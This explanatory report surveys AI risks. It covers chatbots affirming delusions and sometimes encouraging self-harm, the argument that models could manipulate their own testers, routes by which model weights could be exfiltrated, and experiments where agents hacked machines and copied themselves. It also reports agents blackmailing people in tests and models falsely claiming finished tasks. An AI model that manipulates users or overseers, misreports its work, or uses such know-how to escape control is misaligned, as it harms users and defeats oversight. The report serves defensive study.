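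The worst outcomes on record come from individual cases. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o. Users came to believe, for example, that they had discovered faster-than-light travel or woken a conscious being. More than a third of the chatbots' messages told users that they or their ideas had grand significance, and about a fifth presented the chatbot as sentient. One user, who believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

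Moore and colleagues found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%.

These logs are good evidence of what the chatbots wrote, but much weaker evidence that the chatbots caused the delusions, since some of these people might have become deluded anyway. The logs also don't show how common such cases are, because the researchers recruited people who reported harm and left out logs without signs of delusion.

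In a rough estimate based on 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025, Sharma and colleagues found that about one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance because Claude confirmed a delusion. At that rate, a service with 100 million daily conversations would have about 76,000 such conversations a day. Claude rarely invented claims outright. More often, the user offered a suspicion, Claude confirmed it, and the user built on the confirmation. In 0.048% of conversations, the user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief or acted on it, and most of these users gave no sign of regret.

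On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they allege the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They also allege that it reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages people to harm themselves or others. The states want changes to the product, civil penalties and damages. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless developers can show the models are aligned with human values.

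OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company pointed to parental controls and break reminders and promised further safeguards. This response addresses the complaints about children more directly than those about deluded adults.

These are still only allegations, and even a victory for the states might not establish how often ChatGPT causes delusions. The suits use consumer protection law to accuse OpenAI of misleading people about known risks, and a court could find that it did so without answering that question.

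### The argument that developers are at risk too

The people in these cases were members of the public, and the chatbots had no evident aim beyond the conversation. Some writers on AI risk go further and argue that a sufficiently capable system would be unsafe even for its own developers and testers to talk to. The argument has four premises:

1. The system can model the particular person who reads its output.
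2. It has a reason to influence that person.
3. The person can't tell that this is happening.
4. The person has access or authority that would be useful to the system.

If all four hold, every test conversation also gives the system a chance to influence the people who decide what happens to it. This is awkward because talking to a model is one of the main ways to find out whether it is safe.

There is little evidence for the first premise. The model in Williams and colleagues' experiments sorted users into two types, which is far easier than predicting what would sway one specific engineer. Personal information has also been of little use to models. It added less than half a point to persuasion in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and giving the chatbot a memory of past conversations had mostly no effect in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. But a system may not need to know much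 about its reader. The AI that beat champion debaters did so because its replies were long, fast and full of factual claims.

The second premise is true in a narrow sense of any model trained on approval, since pleasing the reader raises its score. But that incentive is only to get a good rating. The model would have a reason to seek something else from a tester, such as wider network access, only if it had a goal that the tester's decision could help or hinder. An ordinary task might create such a goal if finishing it depends on a reviewer's consent. In some tests, agents have pressured or blackmailed people. How often a model would do this in normal work is far less certain.

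Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid raters who score it, so it can learn only the tricks that work on the average rater. A developer who chats with the model for hours loses that protection.

It is less clear whether people can tell when a model is influencing them. OpenAI's testers sensed that something was wrong with the GPT-4o update but did not identify it as flattery. Users of the covertly persuasive chatbot built by Velez and colleagues rated it as more biased than the ordinary version. But participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the flattering replies as better, and people who debated an AI were poor at noticing its false claims. The record is also skewed towards clumsy attempts, because people don't report influence they don't notice.

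The fourth premise depends on how a company organises its work. Some developers can change a model's training, connect it to the internet or approve its release, while a tester might not be able to do any of these things. The GPT-4o episode shows that a model can influence a decision without having a plan or talking to whoever makes the decision. Trial users liked the model, their approval produced good figures, and those figures led OpenAI to release it.

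The second premise is the weakest for present systems. It is also much easier to shift someone's opinion of a policy by several points, or make them feel more justified in a quarrel, than to get a wary engineer to break a security rule. The argument is reasonable for future systems, but the experiments so far don't show how capable those systems would have to be.

Yudkowsky's AI-box role-plays, in which some gatekeepers agreed to release a human player pretending to be a confined AI, are weak evidence that talking to a model is risky, though people convinced of the risk cited them for years. Without the transcripts, nobody can check whether a gatekeeper gave in to a psychological trick, a good argument or an appeal that would work only in a game, or try the same approach on other people. The gatekeepers volunteered because they were confident they could resist, so their results can't be generalised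 to trained staff. They also knew that no real AI would go free, so they had much less to lose by giving in.

### Forewarning people and sharing decisions

One reply to the argument is that people resist when they know someone is trying to persuade them. Two studies give this some support. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who had recognized Claude's advice as bad were less inclined to follow Claude afterwards. Kirk and colleagues found that the friendliest version of their chatbot put people off.

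Knowing that a reply comes from an AI does not seem to help people resist its influence. When Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person, flattery affected both groups about equally. A specific warning that the system may be trying to manipulate them could work better than a label. But even with that warning, a developer who uses the model for real work eventually has to accept some of its claims, and a capable system might limit its manipulation to those.

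Sharing decisions looks like the stronger defence. Suppose that a system has a one in 10,000 chance of persuading any given employee to grant it access, and that it has 10,000 separate conversations. If *p* is the chance of success in each conversation and *n* is the number of conversations, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

which here comes to about 63%. Now suppose that access requires two people, and that the system has to persuade each of them independently. The chance for each pair falls to one in 100 million, and over 10,000 attempts the total is about 0.01%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a risk that is negligible in one conversation may not be negligible across a company, and how much a second signature could help.

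The calculation depends heavily on the reviewers making mistakes independently. Two reviewers who read the same persuasive report from the model are likely to make the same mistake. A second reviewer is more useful if they have never talked to the system and check its claims against evidence it did not supply. Another model can also fail as a reviewer. In the booking experiment, the filter caught the lies but missed the subtler steering.

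Developers also need to take testers' objections seriously. After overruling its testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update, OpenAI committed to blocking releases based on such concerns, even when the metrics look good.

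## How a model's weights could leave the developer's systems

Access to the weights would be among the most damaging things a criminal or a model could persuade an employee to grant, because nobody can recall a copy once it has left the developer's systems. There are other ways to get that access, but access alone is not enough.

### What has to happen

Anyone who takes weights without permission has to reach the place where the file is stored. They also have to be able to read the file, which a developer can keep encrypted and unlock only on the machines that run the model. They then need a way to get it out, either over the network or on a physical drive, and enough time to do so before someone notices and cuts them off.

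| Step | Outside attacker | Employee | Model working inside the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the file | Has to break in, often through several systems | May have access as part of the job | Has whatever access its tools provide |
| Read it | Needs stolen keys or control of a machine that unlocks the file | May need only a colleague's approval | Needs credentials that cover the weights |
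| Get it out | Usually depends on the network | Can use the network or carry out a drive | Depends on the network or a person's help |
| Finish in time | May stay hidden for months | Knows the routines but risks prison | Works fast, but the developer can record every command |

An AI agent's commands usually run on a different machine from the one that holds its weights. Unless the developer has connected the two carelessly, a model that tries to copy its weights has to get past the same security controls as anyone else. Models have copied themselves in experiments, but test machines lack the defences of a well-run laboratory.

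### Why a model at work resembles an insider

A model that writes code and runs training jobs is an insider, because its work already gives it part of what a thief would need. It has valid credentials and can read internal code and documents, and its activity looks like ordinary work because most of it is. It won't trigger alarms designed to detect outsiders.

Anthropic has adopted this view. One of its goals for January 2027 is to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". Its records of AI agents could be more complete than any employer's records of its staff, because agents work by writing text and commands that the company can store.

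A developer could weaken its own defences by letting AI agents inherit the permissions of the staff who run them. Some of the experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 study of weight security insisted that the number of people with access had to fall to the low tens. Cutting the list to 20 people achieves little if each of them runs hundreds of such agents. But few jobs require anyone to read the whole weights file. RAND recommends giving staff a narrow software interface that lets them use the weights without being able to copy them, and the same interface would work for agents.

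### Size, time and limits on outgoing data

The size of the weights gives defenders an advantage that they don't have with a password or a secret formula. The time needed to send a file is

time = parameters × bytes per parameter × 8 ÷ bits sent per second

where a parameter is one of the model's weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At a gigabit (a billion bits) per second, that takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At ten megabits per second it takes 800,000 seconds, or just over nine days.

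A developer can therefore gain time by capping how much data may leave the place where the weights are stored. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, however they broke in. Most defences block a particular method of theft, but a cap works equally well against a spy, an employee or a model, even if they use a method nobody has thought of yet. It does not stop someone from carrying out a drive, so the developer still needs guards and searches.

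Compression and smaller models reduce the advantage:

| Model | File size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, 1 byte each | 1,000 GB | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
| 1 trillion parameters, half a byte each | 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days |
| 100 billion parameters, 1 byte each | 100 GB | 13 minutes | 22 hours |
| 100 billion parameters, half a byte each | 50 GB | 7 minutes | 11 hours |

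Storing each parameter less precisely usually makes a model slightly worse, but a thief may accept that. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) argues that developers should expect this, though it still lists strict upload limits among the simplest and most effective defences.

The harder problem is that the service must also send data to customers. Suppose a chatbot service handles a million conversations at once, each producing 50 tokens per second, and a token takes up four bytes. The service sends 200 megabytes of text per second, or a terabyte in about 83 minutes. No cap on the whole service that allows this traffic could protect the weights. But a server handling 100 of those conversations sends only 20 kilobytes per second, so it would take about 19 months to send a terabyte. Tight caps on individual servers can therefore work if the developer also monitors the total,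 because small leaks from thousands of servers add up.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing the legitimate traffic. Ordinary language compresses much better than weights do, so a developer could shrink the outgoing text and lower the cap on outgoing data to match. The paper also proposes placing a weaker model between users and the most capable one. The weaker model would write the full replies and send the stronger model questions that it can answer in very few bits.

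Some of the experts whom RAND interviewed thought caps extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Judging by the arithmetic, both could be right about different systems. A cap also only delays the loss of the weights. Nine days is plenty if an alarm goes off on the first day, but RAND notes that most of the advanced groups behind state hacking go undiscovered for years.

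### RAND's five security levels

RAND's study lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, in nine categories. Some are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting outdated software or using a stolen password. Others involve bribing or blackmailing staff, getting an accomplice hired, compromising a supplier or entering the building. The most extreme are armed break-ins and military takeover. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets, and some are cheap. For example, a USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device costs $180.

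Securing one route well doesn't make up for leaving another poorly protected. A company can encrypt its main copy of the weights perfectly and still lose them through a second copy that a researcher made for an experiment and forgot about.

RAND therefore defined five levels of security, each named for the strongest attacker it should usually stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the scale along with the resources each kind of attacker might use in a single operation.

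| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation | Some of the measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept on servers and never on laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but more access | Interfaces that make copying hard, two independent layers of security |
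| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million | Output limits built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but much less about the last two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that some of the technology it needs might take five years to develop.

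The scale ranks human attackers, so it has no obvious place for a model. A model used inside a laboratory has an insider's access, which suggests SL3 as a minimum. But SL3 assumes an insider with modest skills and resources, not a model that can hack as well as a professional team and run in many copies at once. Measures from the higher levels that work regardless of who the attacker is, such as hardware limits on output, seem a better match.

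### What developers say about their own security

Developers more readily publish the level of security they think a given ability requires than the level they have reached. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published safety policies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In her talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that no laboratory had said so publicly.

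Anthropic has given the most detail. Its *Activating ASL3 protections* (May 2025) announced more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. They include a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights, and preliminary caps on outgoing data. The company's standard covered criminal groups, corporate spies and its own employees, roughly the attackers in SL3. It excluded sophisticated insiders and those working for a state.

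*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* disputes that the company met even this standard. Claude also runs in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The essay argues that if some of those companies' staff could get at the weights, Anthropic is not protected against corporate spies there. It describes a possible route and doesn't claim that anyone has used it. Outsiders have little way to settle the dispute, because a company that published its defences in full would be helping attackers.

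Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) recommends industry-wide security at roughly SL4 once models can substitute for the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, or can automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic does not promise to reach SL4 by itself.

Google also bases its security levels on what a model can do. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Google raised the standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+" in the April 2026 edition of its policy. This is SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-funded attackers who don't work for a state. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reported that the 2025 edition called for Level 4 once a model could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI. These are targets, and they don't show how much of the work Google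 has done.

### Known leaks and thefts

The Meta and Mistral leaks of 2023 and 2024 showed that complete weights can leak. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a later breach at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for other businesses. On 6 October 2026, the company found that someone was using its internal credentials. At first it saw no sign that the intruders had reached customers' models or datasets. On 24 October, hackers exploited a security incident at one of its cloud suppliers to break into its development machines. On 10 November, Fireworks AI confirmed that the hackers had accessed some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights.

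An incomplete set of weights may be useless or nearly as good as the whole, depending on what is missing. The hackers may not have been after weights. The report links the attack to a trade in which criminals break into accounts and resell access to the models, which requires stealing computing time but not the models. The case still shows how a company can lose control of weights through a supplier, and how long it can take to find out what intruders reached.

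None of these cases is a theft of complete weights from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. That is mildly reassuring about ordinary criminals, who tend to sell or publish what they steal, but much less so about states, which have strong reasons to keep a theft secret. Many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

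### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can get part of a model's value without obtaining its weights. In *distillation*, someone asks a strong model many questions and trains another model to give similar answers. Developers do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. It becomes a security problem when a competitor does it secretly and against the terms of service.

Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. Digital Watch's *Anthropic uncovers large-scale AI model theft operations* reports that the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September 2026, three American security agencies warned that six firms based in China had run large distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn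 of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

The defences against theft hardly help here. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts come to fewer than 700 per account, which a busy customer could easily reach. If each reply had 1,000 tokens, the replies would total about 64 gigabytes, a small fraction of the size of a trillion-parameter model. The company also sends this data out on purpose, because answering questions is its business. RAND's SL3 includes limits on how much any one set of credentials can use a model, but someone with thousands of accounts can stay under them.

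Distillation transfers much less than theft does. The new model learns only from the original's answers to the copier's questions, so it can miss skills that those questions never drew on. It has different weights and may have a different design. Unlike a thief, the copier also needs a decent model to start from and the compute to train it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's protections against misuse, such as refusing to help with biological weapons. Stolen weights keep the refusals the developer trained into the model, but the thief can remove most such safeguards, as Google DeepMind (2025) points out.

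Research ideas are another partial substitute for the weights, and they are harder to guard. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that better methods roughly halved the compute needed to reach a given level of language model performance every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival with plenty of chips might gain more from several such methods than from one stolen model that will soon be out of date. A cap on outgoing data won't stop an idea from leaking in a conversation or at a conference. The company's own AI tools can also leak ideas. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may reveal a restricted method to an employee who isn't cleared to see it.

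### What strong security costs

SL1 and SL2 are mostly good practice and place little burden on a laboratory, but the higher levels change how people work. At SL5, researchers would work with the weights on a network with no outside connection. Under the scheme set out by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, protecting ideas to the same standard could mean a ban on remote work, travel restrictions and even living quarters on site. At SL4, the scheme would already forbid AI coding assistants that run on someone else's servers.

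Nobody has published a good estimate of how much extreme security would slow research. Anthropic set out to learn more by building a small imitation of a laboratory under such security. Anthropic's *Previous goals* says the company postponed the first phase from May to September 2026 to put more effort into ordinary security improvements. It also says early discussions had left the company sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. In October Anthropic reported that it had built prototype environments to measure the loss of productivity, though it had not concentrated on the matching physical security. It gave no figure for the loss, but it planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon.

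Whether strong security is worth a slowdown in research depends on the size of the slowdown and the chance of theft. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its rivals, a theft would erase that lead, and strong security would prevent theft completely but slow research by a quarter. Over a year, the security would shorten the lead by three months, so it would be worthwhile if the chance of theft that year was above 50%. If it slowed research by only 5%, the lead would shrink by 18 days, and a 10% chance of theft would be enough to justify it. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the harm a thief could do with the model, which would outweigh the commercial loss if the system were dangerous enough.

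Anthropic objects to adopting the strongest security measures alone because the most careful company would then fall behind, and those with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's earlier policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. Under the newer policy, some measures, including RAND's higher security levels, make sense only if competitors adopt them too. The problem is real, but the argument is also convenient for a company that wants to continue development, and any of its rivals can use it.

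A second objection is that guarding the best model achieves less if anyone can download one that is nearly as capable. *Securing AI from exfiltration* notes that most of the known leading Chinese models are open-weight. This weakens the case for protecting models whose abilities are already widely available, but not the case for protecting the first model with a new and dangerous ability, because even a few months' delay could give others time to prepare.

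Others think the industry is aiming too low. A critic replying to *The Checklist*, an essay on what succeeding at AI safety would require, argues that SL4 would be too weak for an AI capable of transforming the economy. SL4 is meant to protect against the standard operations of state agencies, but stealing the weights of such an AI would be a top priority for them.

The best argument for starting early is that secure buildings, vetted staff and trustworthy hardware can take years to arrange, so a developer that waits until its models clearly need SL5 will not have it in time. Developers can start now with caps on outgoing data, interfaces that prevent copying, and chips that keep weights encrypted even while the model runs. These measures restrict what can be done with the weights but leave most research unaffected. They would help against spies and also hinder a model that tried to copy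 itself out.

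## How a copied model could keep running and spread

A model that copied itself out of a laboratory would still have to get the copy running on another machine and keep it running without an owner's help. If it succeeded, each copy could try to do the same, and the copies might multiply faster than anyone could shut them down.

### The replication cycle

Replication takes five steps:

1. Obtain a machine, either by breaking into one or by renting one.
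2. Install the weights and the scaffolding. The model can send the weights from the machine it already runs on or, if they are public, download them again.
3. Start inference. The software that runs the model has to suit the new machine's chips and operating system, and getting it to work often takes some troubleshooting.
4. Stay running, even though the owner may notice the intruder, the machine may restart or the rent may fall due.
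5. Repeat the process from the new machine.

A model can be good at every step and still fail most attempts to complete them all. If it succeeds at each of the first four steps 80% of the time, it completes all four only 41% of the time. But a failed attempt may matter little if the model can try again on another machine.

A model's size limits where it can run. Some leading models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). At one byte each, 5 trillion parameters would fill 63 specialised chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Groups of chips that large are mostly in data centres, where whoever is paying for them will probably notice if they are being used for something else. A model with 30 billion parameters fits on a single chip, so it could run undetected in far more places, but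 it is also less capable, including at breaking into computers.

An agent could also copy itself without copying the model's weights. The instructions and memories that distinguish one agent from another may take up only about 50 kilobytes of text. An agent could pass these files to a second agent that sends its requests to the same commercial model. Such copies need almost no hardware, but the company that runs the model can stop them by closing their accounts.

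### How an AI worm differs from ordinary malware

A *worm* is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, describe two that spread in 2017. WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage. Both exploited a flaw for which a patch had been available for months.

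An ordinary worm breaks into machines using only methods its programmers chose in advance. Because it doesn't have to devise new ones, it can be tiny and attack a new machine within seconds. But it can't infect a machine on which none of its methods work, so installing the right patches stops it.

An *AI worm* uses a language model to work out how to enter each new machine. It can check what software the machine runs, try an attack, read the error message and try something else. Patching a flaw closes one route, but the model may find another, such as a password that someone left on a neighbouring computer. Skilled human attackers also adapt their methods, but their time is expensive, so they concentrate on valuable targets. Guan and colleagues argue that an AI worm running on stolen computing power could tailor its attacks to every machine it reaches, at no extra cost to whoever released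 it.

This flexibility requires a model that is large and slow. The weights take up gigabytes, and each attack needs many rounds of inference. An infected machine without a powerful chip has to send its requests to a machine that has one. Defenders can look for large data transfers and for chips under heavy load when their owners aren't using them.

### Tests of copying and related skills

In late 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models had made running copies of themselves. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B in 90%. The researchers concluded that AI had crossed a "red line". A reply essay, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, answers "yes and no" on whether this should worry anyone, and criticises gaps in the study's statistics.

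The task was also much easier than a reader might expect from the term "red line". The models put their copies on a separate file system and did not have to break into a defended computer. Copying a file and starting a program is routine system administration that a short script could do. The result is still useful because neither model was among the strongest of its time. If these models could already copy and start themselves, the remaining obstacles to replication were getting onto other machines and staying there.

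The British government's AI Security Institute examined a wider range of skills in 2025 with *RepliBench*, which divides replication into obtaining the weights, installing them on new machines, obtaining money or compute, and keeping control of the machines. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues wrote 20 families of tasks to cover these skills. The tasks included opening an account with a cloud provider, copying weights past security measures, and setting up a copy that could then set up a copy of its own. The researchers simulated outside services where they could.

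In 15 of the 20 families, the best model had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This fell to 9 of 20 when the researchers used only the hardest versions. The standard is generous, because a model that succeeds just 7% of the time would meet it if the attempts are independent. That success rate may be good enough for a model that can retry unnoticed, but not for one whose first failure sets off an alarm.

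Models did well with clearly defined interfaces, such as cloud providers' websites and cryptocurrency payments. They had trouble getting past realistic defences around model weights and setting up copies that would keep running. The scores may understate what the models could do, because some claimed to have finished when they had done nothing, and others refused to continue once they noticed the environment was simulated.

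Failing the AI Security Institute's test is stronger evidence that a model can't copy itself and keep running than passing is that it can, because a model that can do every part might still fail to put them together. The same is true of the twelve tasks that Kinniment and colleagues set in 2023.

### Breaking in and copying in a single run

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested the steps together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. An agent had to find a weakness in a web application, use it to obtain login details, and install a working model on the machine, along with a copy of the agent's own scaffolding and instructions. The researchers had built each target with one of four kinds of weakness.

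Qwen models could copy their own weights, but Claude and GPT models could not because their weights stay on their developers' servers. The researchers had the Claude and GPT models install Qwen instead, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

| Model doing the work | Model it installed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% |
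| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 6–19% |
| Claude Opus 4, from May 2025 | Qwen | About 5% |

The success rate rose from about 5% to 81% within a year, but the Qwen results are closer to real replication. When Opus 4.6 succeeds, it leaves behind a machine running Qwen. That copy can attack another target, but only with Qwen's abilities, and no Qwen model succeeded in more than a third of attempts. Opus could spread at its own success rate only if its copies ran Opus, which would require its weights to get out first.

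The smaller Qwen model, which ran on a single chip, did better than one with more than four times as many parameters. So a model's file size is a poor guide to its ability to replicate, and small models can become more dangerous without better hardware.

### A week on a simulated company network

In June 2026, Guan and colleagues, led from the University of Toronto, published a test of a complete AI worm. They built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and small internet-connected devices, and gave each at least one security weakness common in real companies. The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one 80-gigabyte chip. It started on one attacking machine with no knowledge of the network, and no human helped it afterwards.

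In 15 seven-day runs, the worm gained full control of an average of 23.1 machines per run and started a copy of itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies averaged about five generations. Growth was roughly linear at first, then slowed as the easy targets ran out.

Only 44% of individual attacks succeeded. In most of the failures, the model had chosen a suitable method but made mistakes in carrying it out. The worm made up for this by trying again. When one copy gave up on a machine, another could try a different approach, and the copies shared any passwords they found. After a week, the worm still had not entered about 30% of the network, so some machines must have been much harder to enter than others. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, three attempts per machine would have been enough to enter 82% of them.

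The scaffolding accounts for much of the model's success. It divided each attack into phases, made the model abandon approaches that kept failing, and gave it written guidance for its current situation. Guan and colleagues also built tools to handle most of the installation, because the model made too many errors doing it alone. With the tools, 88% of the break-ins led to a new copy. Poor scaffolding may partly explain why small models appeared incapable of such attacks in earlier tests.

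The researchers also added three machines with flaws that had become public only after the model's training ended. The worm could read public advisories about these flaws, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. This matters because organisations often take weeks or months to patch their systems. Several times, the worm rewrote its own code after a failure without being told to improve itself. The researchers therefore put the containment outside the virtual machines, where the worm couldn't alter it.

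In the main runs, a copy of the worm that captured a machine with a suitable chip did not have to get a model working there. The researchers had only 30 chips for several simultaneous networks, so all the copies used a shared pool of running models. In a separate test with real chips, the worm got a model working in 68.8% of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the shared pool may have made the spread look faster than it would be for an attacker who started with a single chip.

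Only five of the 33 machines counted as having such chips. In a real outbreak, defenders could look for those first, since the other infected machines would depend on them for every decision. The copies could still switch to a model running somewhere else, so this would not be a complete defence.

### Small models on household devices

A worm that needs an expensive chip can run on fewer devices. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), Anthropic researchers tested whether a worm could run without such a chip. They focused on devices such as smart ovens and cheap Android television boxes, which are numerous and often badly secured.

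The researchers first tested whether such hardware could run a useful model. They split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. No box had enough memory for the whole model, so each ran a small part of it. This worked, but at a speed of only 0.39 tokens per second, according to Wallstreetcn's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a detailed Chinese report on the research. At that rate, 1,000 tokens take 43 minutes. If attacking a machine and installing a copy took 100,000 tokens, one group of boxes would need three days just to generate them.

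The researchers divided up the model themselves, and the boxes shared one local network. Few homes have 15 television boxes, so a copied model outside the experiment would have to connect boxes in different homes over slower links and keep running when owners switched some of them off.

Wallstreetcn also reports a calculation based on Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices that had more than two million machines at its peak. Working in groups of 15, those machines could run about 133,000 copies of the model. Wallstreetcn puts their combined output at 80,000 tokens per second, equivalent to 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips, though at the measured speed it would be only about 52,000. The network would be hard to switch off because it has no centre, but at either speed, one of the largest such networks on record would provide no more computing power than a modest rack of servers.

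The second experiment tested the third step of the cycle, getting a model to run on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, installed a Llama model on eight of nine types of hardware, including a Mac and a small robotics computer. When an agent got stuck, the researchers started a new one and gave it the old one's notes. The success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones, without further training. A worm that passed on such notes could get better at spreading. Letting the small model ask Claude Opus 4.8 for advice didn't help, according to Wallstreetcn, because the small model couldn't come up with useful questions.

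The third experiment combined the steps on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

Several things made the task easier. The machines accepted connections without a password, so the worm didn't have to break in. The researchers told it to spread, and their software started it. GLM-5.2 also installed a copy of a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, instead of itself. Small models more capable than Llama had failed to complete the cycle, so Llama could hardly have continued the spread on its own. In the Palisade study, too, a strong model installed a weaker one.

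Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate, and that small self-copying models might be possible soon afterwards. Small models have improved quickly, so the forecast that they will match GLM-5.2 is plausible. But a small model that did so would only have passed the same simplified test. A worm in real homes would also have to get past any security on the devices, run on hardware as slow as a television box, and install a model capable enough to keep spreading.

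### Growth and removal

Whether an outbreak grows depends on how fast the copies multiply and how fast defenders remove them. If the number of copies doubles every *d* days and defenders clear a share *c* of them each day, then

copies tomorrow = copies today × 2^(1/*d*) × (1 − *c*)

Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies of a worm on household devices to double within days. If it doubles every three days, it grows by 26% a day. To cancel out that growth, defenders have to clear 20.6% of the infected machines each day (1 − 2^(−1/3)). The table shows what happens to 1,000 copies over 30 days.

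| Share cleared each day | Copies after 30 days |
|---|---|
| None | 1,024,000 |
| 10% | About 43,000 |
| 20% | About 1,270 |
| 25% | About 180 |
| 30% | About 23 |

Small differences in the removal rate have a large effect because they compound. In this example, clearing 10% of the machines each day prevents 96% of the growth, but the outbreak still ends up 43 times larger than it began. Clearing 25% each day makes the outbreak shrink.

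Epidemiologists express the same idea with the reproduction number, the average number of new infections each infection causes. If a worm doubles every three days, each copy makes a new one about every 4.3 days on average. If the average copy survives for less time than that, it doesn't replace itself and the worm dies out. Defenders can therefore take longer to find some copies, as long as the average lifetime stays below 4.3 days.

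The calculation assumes that there are always more machines to infect, which favours the worm, since real targets run out. It also assumes that defenders clear the same share of infected machines each day however large the outbreak becomes, which may favour the defenders. At 20% a day, they would have to fix 200 machines in an outbreak of 1,000 but 200,000 in an outbreak of a million, most of them in the homes of people who don't know that their television box is infected. Defenders also have to close the weakness that let the worm in, or another copy can reinfect the machine.

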